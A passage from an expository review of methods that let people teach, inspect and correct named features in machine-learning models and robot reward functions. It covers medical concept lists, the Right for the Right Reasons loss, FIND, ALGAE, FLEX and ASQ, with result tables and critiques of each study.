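|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting list entries | 71% | 78% | 78% | 61% |
| Labelling whole examples | 61% | 75% | 60% | 58% |
| Choosing key words for topics | 60% | 81% | 65% | 61% |
| Random forest, not readable | – | 94% | – | 67% |

The lists matched the intended concepts much better than the two alternatives did, but making them readable lowered accuracy by 16 points on restaurants and 6 on patients. The time advantage may be larger than the table shows. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite earlier research in which people judged a feature in a fraction of the time they needed to label an example, and reading a patient's whole record is especially slow.

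However, the simulated user never made a mistake, so no wrong entry could get onto a list. The researchers acknowledge that real people may accept a code that seems to fit but makes the concept worse.

A companion paper, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, reports the only test with a real user, an interview with one practising psychiatrist. The psychiatrist built lists for insomnia, anxiety and overweight, found most decisions "almost instantaneous", and didn't mind some irrelevant proposals. The hard decisions were about codes that are clearly associated with a condition but aren't part of it, such as group psychotherapy for anxiety and type II diabetes for overweight.

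The finished list for overweight included two codes for type II diabetes, a glucose test and a diabetes drug, so a slim patient with diabetes could count as overweight. The name alone would be misleading, but anyone who reads the list can see the problem and delete the codes. This is an advantage over a network that computes "overweight" in a hidden way.

### What the effort buys

Each novice gave 30 traces to teach a robot three features. In the simulations, teaching three concepts took three starting entries and at most 30 decisions, each much quicker than a trace. This work gives the user dimensions whose meaning she chose. The similarity study used 1,000 answers for two features and produced no readable dimension, but ten people shared the answering and others could reuse the result.

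Feature traces are a better use of effort for a user who can name and show what she wants. Written definitions take even less effort, but they need inputs that already have names. For example, the owner of a coffee robot can't define "too close to the laptop" by accepting and rejecting pixels.

The choice is harder for someone who wants the robot to move in a way that feels comfortable. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature that may be too abstract to teach, since a person may not know where to start or end the trace. She can still say which two of three paths are alike. But if one pair of paths stays equally far from her and another pair moves at the same speed, her answer depends on whether she cares more about distance or speed, so it mixes what she notices with what she prefers. Some participants in the *SIRL* study reported this kind of difficulty even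 with only two features.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest choosing later questions based on what the embedding has already learned. If the software could find paths that differ in only one respect, the questions would be easier to answer, and the user might recognise a feature that she couldn't have named beforehand. She could then use traces to teach the software that feature.

An engineer could also leave the similarity embedding as it is and ask the user to mark a few paths as comfortable or uncomfortable. The difference between the two groups gives a direction, just as contrasting seed words do in a word embedding. The user could then check her comfort scores along that direction on new paths. If a score were wrong, she wouldn't know whether the error came from the robot's speed, its distance from her or something else she has no word for.

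## Targeted feedback on named dimensions

Overwriting a concept value for one photograph, or steering one search, changes a single result. If the mug's owner wants the robot to carry tomorrow's coffee differently, her correction has to change something that the software keeps. With named dimensions, there are four things she could change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The weight on a dimension | Penalise closeness to the laptop more heavily |
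| The definition of a dimension | Measure closeness to any electronic device, not only the laptop |
| The set of dimensions | Add closeness to the laptop, which was missing |
| The data about a dimension | Demonstrate the task again while attending to the laptop |

Any of these changes could move the arm's current path away from the laptop, but they affect later paths differently. A higher weight on closeness to the laptop doesn't protect a phone. A broader definition protects the phone too, but may also keep the arm away from a desk lamp that the user doesn't care about. After adding a feature, the software has to relearn the weights, because the old ones may have compensated for its absence. New demonstrations have no effect until the software retrains on them, and it has to infer what she meant them to show.

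### One sentence, with and without named features

Suppose the owner types "stay away from the laptop". In the earlier example with three unnamed dimensions, her push changed the path's embedding from (0.41, −1.20, 2.37) to (0.18, −0.85, 2.90). Her sentence doesn't match any of the three dimensions, so the software can only use it as evidence that she prefers the new path. Many changes to the weights would fit that preference. Raising the third weight by 1 gives the new path an advantage of 0.53, and lowering the first weight by 2 gives it an advantage of 0.46.

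These two repairs can favour different paths in other comparisons. If path P exceeds path Q by (0.30, −0.10, 0.20), raising the third weight favours P by 0.20, but lowering the first weight favours Q by 0.60. The owner's sentence does not determine which repair the software should make.

If the dimensions are tilt and closeness to the laptop, the sentence identifies closeness as the relevant one but doesn't specify how much it matters. Suppose the direct path has a closeness of 0.9, and a detour has a closeness of 0.2 but an added penalty of 0.5 because it is longer. With a weight of 0.5 on closeness, the total penalty is 0.45 for the direct path and 0.60 for the detour, so the arm still passes over the laptop. With a weight of 1, the totals are 0.90 and 0.70, and the robot takes the detour. It is also unclear from the sentence whether she means only this laptop or anything that coffee could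 ruin.

### Penalising the wrong reasons

A person can also correct a model's reasons when its inputs have names or clear locations. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let people mark inputs that should not affect a prediction. Training then penalises the model for depending on them. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

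The first term penalises wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked input $d$ as irrelevant to example $n$, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the prediction changes when that input changes slightly. The third term is ordinary weight decay on the parameters $\theta_i$.

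In the earlier example, the laptop always stood in the middle of the desk, so the robot's weights on closeness to the laptop ($w_1$) and to the middle of the desk ($w_2$) fitted the data whenever they added up to 1. If the owner marks the second input as irrelevant, the loss gains a term proportional to $w_2^2$, because the derivative with respect to that input is $w_2$. The value of $w_2^2$ is 16 for the weights (5, −4), 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0 for (1, 0). Only (1, 0) fits the data without a penalty, so the owner has resolved the ambiguity without moving the laptop.

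Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square added in one corner. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. The network's accuracy was 99.6% in training but 55% on the test. When they marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits.

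Another experiment tested how many examples a person would have to mark. In a set of tiny coloured images, two rules separated the classes equally well, and without any marks the network always learned the one about the corner pixels. Marking the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it switch to the other rule. Fifty marked images were enough if every training step included some of them.

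The penalty strength, $\lambda_1$, is hard to choose. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide because those data usually contain the same false cue. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about equally large.

If nobody knows which inputs a model should rely on, the software can train a series of models, penalising each for depending on the inputs that most affected earlier models' predictions. An expert then picks the model that relies on the most sensible inputs. On the digits, the second model did not depend on the grey squares, but some of the last model's predictions depended on them again.

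Users can mark an input only as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model, studied by Caruana and others, that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. A doctor who marked asthma as irrelevant would remove the dangerous rule, but the model would still miss that asthma raises the risk. The method also suits named columns better than pixels, because the same mark on an "asthma" column works for every patient, whereas an object such as a laptop covers different pixels in each image and needs new marks each time.

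A model's explanations may also improve more than its behaviour. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted several kinds of false cue in images and compared ways of training on people's marks. The results depended strongly on the training objective. Using the marks to create additional training data gave the clearest improvement, raising accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points, but only where the false cue could be separated from the object.

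### Switching off features of a text classifier

Marking inputs one example at a time is slow, and it corrects only the examples that someone looks at. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked people to judge the dimensions of a trained classifier instead. Their networks turned each text into 30 numbers, and a final layer converted these into class probabilities. The method works as follows:

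1. For each dimension, the software collects the phrases that activate it most in the training texts and displays them as a word cloud, with stronger phrases in larger type.
2. Ten crowd workers say which class the word cloud suggests, if any.
3. If the majority's answer differs from the class that the dimension supports in the final layer, the software switches the dimension off.
4. The software retrains the final layer on the original data and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

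Switching off means multiplying the dimension's weights by zero:

$$\mathbf p = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl((W \odot Q)\,\mathbf f + \mathbf b\bigr).$$

Here $\mathbf f$ is the list of 30 numbers, $W$ the final layer's weights and $\mathbf b$ its constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. $Q$ is a table of ones with the same shape as $W$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. To switch off dimension $i$, the software fills column $i$ of $Q$ with zeros. Kirichenko and colleagues also changed only the last layer, by retraining it on balanced data. The method described here leaves the original data unchanged and gets its new information from people's judgments.

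The judgments improved a classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. The classifier had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider, as signs of atheism. On average, the workers' answers switched off 14 of the 30 dimensions. On web pages about religion, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.731 to 0.799. On new posts from the same newsgroups, where the names still helped, it fell from 0.853 to 0.828.

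Results on gender bias were mixed. One classifier labeled short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse, and made more mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses. After about 11 dimensions were switched off based on the workers' answers, a bias measure based on false positives fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and one based on false negatives fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But for a classifier of abusive language, switching off 12 dimensions made the bias worse.

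Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that many of the remaining dimensions responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers had reasonably judged these phrases relevant to abuse. Perhaps retraining on the same biased data gave these mixed dimensions more influence once others were gone. One annotator then switched off every dimension that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced three of the four bias measurements and left the other about the same, but it also lowered the F1 score by up to 4%.

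A person who can only switch a dimension on or off therefore can't separate the abuse from the gender. The work also grows with the size of the embedding. At ten judgments per dimension, 30 dimensions need 300 judgments, while the 768 dimensions before the final layer of the language model BERT would need 7,680.

### Adding a missing feature

Switching off dimensions can't help if the relevant feature is missing. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) use a language model to supply such features for a robot. Their method, ALGAE, starts with a reward based on one feature, the distance to the goal, and learns that feature's weight from a person's demonstrations. It then plans the best path under that reward and compares it with a demonstration. If the two differ too much, ALGAE gives GPT-4o both paths and a description of the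 task. GPT-4o names the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to compute it. ALGAE adds the feature, relearns the weights and repeats the comparison.

ALGAE was tested on a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug, and the arm's paths were scored by normalised reward, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. When the laptop moved after training, ALGAE scored 0.93. A reward learned directly from the raw positions and angles scored 0.38, no better than a random baseline. Features that a language model proposed from the task description alone, without comparing paths, led to a score of 0.54. ALGAE's advantage was smaller for other features. When the missing feature was distance from a person and the person moved, ALGAE scored 0.53 and the language model without comparisons scored 0.50.

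In the simulation, ALGAE also had help that a home robot wouldn't have. The software decided whether to stop adding features by comparing the two paths on the true features, which it is supposed to discover. Peng and colleagues say that a person's judgment would ideally replace this test.

### Adding, generalising and masking

A list that only grows will collect features that no longer matter, and some of its features may be too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which turns a typed correction into three kinds of edit. Suppose the robot's features are distance to the goal and distance to a bowl, and the owner types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" GPT-4o then handles each step:

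1. Add: it decides whether the existing features already cover the correction. They don't, so it proposes distance to the laptop and writes code to compute it.
2. Generalise: it states the intention behind the correction, such as protecting electronics, and checks whether that intention applies to each feature. It then replaces distance to the laptop with distance to electronic objects.
3. Mask: it considers each feature in turn and removes those the task doesn't need, in this case the distance to the bowl.

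The software then learns the weights from demonstrations. The paper argues that language is better for saying which features matter and demonstrations are better for showing how much each one matters. Masking comes last so that it applies to the final version of each feature.

Generalising depends on a list of properties for every object. In one scene description, the laptop is "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic", and the phone is "lightweight", "metal" and "electronic". The language model chooses a property, and the code looks up every object that has it. If the model chose "metal" instead of "electronic", the robot would avoid steel spoons as well as both devices, and nobody would notice the mistake until there was a spoon on the table.

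The first experiment used simple grid worlds in which an agent had to avoid hazards such as a stove. Each scenario started with a faulty feature list that needed particular edits. FLEX competed with ALGAE, which only adds features, with a method that starts from a long list and only masks, and with a single request to GPT-4o for a complete new list. The scores are normalised rewards:

| Edits needed | Add only (ALGAE) | Mask only | Unstructured | FLEX |
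|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Generalise | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalise | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalise | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The experimenters built the scenarios from FLEX's own three operations, so a method with only one of them was bound to do worse when a scenario needed another. The unstructured method is a fairer comparison because it can make any edit. It did almost as well as FLEX on one scenario and much worse on most of the others. This is good evidence that separate steps help GPT-4o, though FLEX also makes many more requests, including one per feature for masking.

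In separate trials of each operation, 8.6% of additions, 5.7% of generalisations and 3.8% of maskings differed from the expected edit. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would include at least one error. Some errors may do little harm, since FLEX scored close to 1 on most scenarios. But an owner who makes corrections for months would get some wrong edits, and she could find them more easily if she could read the list.

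### A correct path from a wrong list

One sequence of corrections in the FLEX paper shows why reading the list would help. A robot arm carries coffee, and its owner really wants to protect all her electronics:

1. There is only a bowl on the table. She wrongly thinks it matters and tells the robot to go near it, so FLEX adds closeness to the bowl.
2. A laptop appears. She tells the robot not to spill on it, and FLEX adds distance to the laptop.
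3. The bowl now overlaps the laptop and draws the arm towards it. She tells the robot to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removes that feature.
4. A phone now overlaps the laptop. The arm avoids both, so she is satisfied and FLEX changes nothing.
5. The laptop is gone, and the arm passes over the phone. She objects, and FLEX widens the laptop feature to all electronic devices.

The robot's path in the fourth scene was correct, but its list of features was already wrong, and its owner could not have discovered this by watching the arm. If she had seen the feature "distance to the laptop" on a screen, she might have noticed that it left out her phone and corrected it before the arm moved over the phone.

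In simulations of such sequences with coffee, a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods did worse as corrections accumulated.

Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm using FLEX, ALGAE and the mask-only method, typing five corrections for each. On seven-point scales, they rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intentions and avoiding unintended changes. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the mask-only method only for understanding their intentions. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. The study did not include the unstructured method.

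The experimenters set the preference for each task and showed participants the ideal path beside the robot's current one, so participants were not correcting the robot according to their own wishes. A real owner has to notice a problem without this comparison, and she may want something unusual. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that a language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, the robot might keep moving an espresso away from a laptop when its owner wants it close.

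Participants saw the robot's paths and a text box, but no list of features. The study therefore tests whether a language model can translate corrections into named features, but not whether people can debug a robot by reading those features.

*Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) let people inspect what the software had learned. Twenty users taught it activities through narrated demonstrations, and it used the same form to explain the program it had learned. Eighteen found the software easy to correct. Most had time for only one round of feedback, which made the programs 16.7% more complete on average, though the benefit varied widely (standard deviation 18.5). The study compared the corrected programs with the same programs before correction, not with programs corrected in another way.

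Correcting a system can also affect what users think of it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports a negative bias among people who gave more detailed feedback to an object detector, although other studies have found that such feedback increases trust. The negative bias may arise because an object is either in an image or not, so every correction points out a clear mistake. A preference about where to carry coffee is less clear-cut, and a user may see her correction as teaching the system.

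### Asking about a neglected feature

In all these methods, the person decides what to correct. A robot could also work out which feature it has too little evidence about and ask the person about it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to guess a person's hidden preference and let the model ask the person when it was unsure. ASQ, the method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), looks for neglected features in the demonstrations themselves.

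Suppose the owner demonstrates the task several times. She always keeps the mug upright, but its distance from the laptop varies. Either she doesn't care about the laptop, or she cares but was concentrating on the mug. ASQ assumes that the probability of a demonstrated path $\tau$ follows

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr),$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the value of feature $i$, $\theta_i$ how much she cares about it and $\beta_i$ how consistently she attends to it. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the probability. If she is attentive but indifferent, with $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = 0$, the product is 0. If she cares a great deal but is distracted, with $\beta = 0$ and $\theta = 5$, it is also 0. Collecting more demonstrations of the same kind can't separate the two cases, so the robot has to ask.

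ASQ finds the features to ask about by measuring how much each one varies. In an invented example, the mug passes the laptop at 10, 35, 20, 50 and 15 centimetres in five demonstrations, a variance of 267.5. The mug's tilt is 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2 degrees, a variance of 0.3. The two variances are in different units, so the software can't compare them directly. It first simulates demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and records the usual variance for each group. If the distance usually has a variance of about 40 for attentive demonstrators and 250 for inattentive ones, a variance of 267.5 suggests that the owner wasn't attending to the distance from the laptop.

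The software calculates the probability of every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable one. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes features that most people wouldn't care about, such as distance to a fork. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

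When the software learns the reward, it gives the first batch of demonstrations little influence over the neglected feature and more over the others, and does the reverse for the new batch. In simulations, this method usually recovered the true reward with fewer new demonstrations than asking about random features did.

### What naming the feature achieved

Merker and colleagues tested these requests on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm carrying a mug. Each participant gave new demonstrations after three kinds of request. In one, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In another, it first showed the path it considered best. In the third, it named the neglected feature, which was distance from a person in one task and from the laptop in the other. The average changes in normalised reward were:

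| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's path | −0.016 |
| Naming the feature | +0.021 |

The difference between the three was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). But the reward runs from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, so naming the feature improved it by only about 2% of that range.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the special weighting, which the software applied to new demonstrations only when the robot had named a feature. Without that weighting, the reward after an explanation changed by −0.017, about the same as after the other requests. With the weighting applied to all three types of request, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on. That is reasonable,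 and knowing what a demonstration is meant to show helps, but the study doesn't establish that naming a feature leads people to give more useful demonstrations.

Naming a feature changed what people demonstrated. They paid less attention to the other features, whose values varied more, and most said they had emphasised the named one. After watching the robot's path, participants often misidentified the feature it had neglected, which suggests that diagnosing a fault from behaviour is hard even with only four possible features.

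However, people interpreted "distance to the laptop" in two ways. Some showed a safe working distance and moved closer than they had without the explanation, while others stayed as far away as they could. The average distance hardly changed. Users can therefore learn from a name which dimension matters without knowing what kind of demonstration would help.

Participants did not find the task easier when the robot named the feature. Five preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. One of those who preferred watching said it was easiest to make the smallest change to an existing path. Showing the path and naming the feature together might suit more people, but the study didn't test this.

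The conditions also favoured explanations. The experimenters told everyone to care about all four features, and the robot always named the right one. In a home, ASQ might ask about a feature that the owner had attended to, or one that she truly doesn't care about. With 12 participants, even the direction of a small effect could depend on the particular people and tasks.

### Faults beneath the named features

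Some corrections don't fit into a list of features. An owner who can't name what makes a movement uncomfortable can't type a useful correction. FLEX also ignores what a correction such as "stay even further away from the laptop" implies about weights. Raising the weight might not help either. FLEX gives the language model an example feature that counts only the moments when the arm is within 0.4 units of an object. If the laptop feature works the same way, it is zero beyond that distance, so no weight can move the arm further out and the software would have to change the feature's definition.

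The named features also depend on the part of the system that locates objects. In FLEX's simulations, the code reads objects' positions and properties from a description of the scene. A home robot would have to get them from its cameras, probably with a neural network whose embedding nobody can read.

Suppose that network mistakes a closed black laptop for a tray. The feature "distance to electronic objects" has a clear name and correct code, but it leaves out the laptop. If the owner types "stay away from the laptop" again, FLEX may match her correction to an existing feature and add nothing. Demonstrating a detour wouldn't help either, because the feature would have the same value on the detour as on the original path.

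As with a concept bottleneck, displaying the feature's current value would at least show her that the robot had failed to recognise the laptop, but she would still need a way to correct the vision network. Neither the FLEX study nor the ASQ study showed participants this value.
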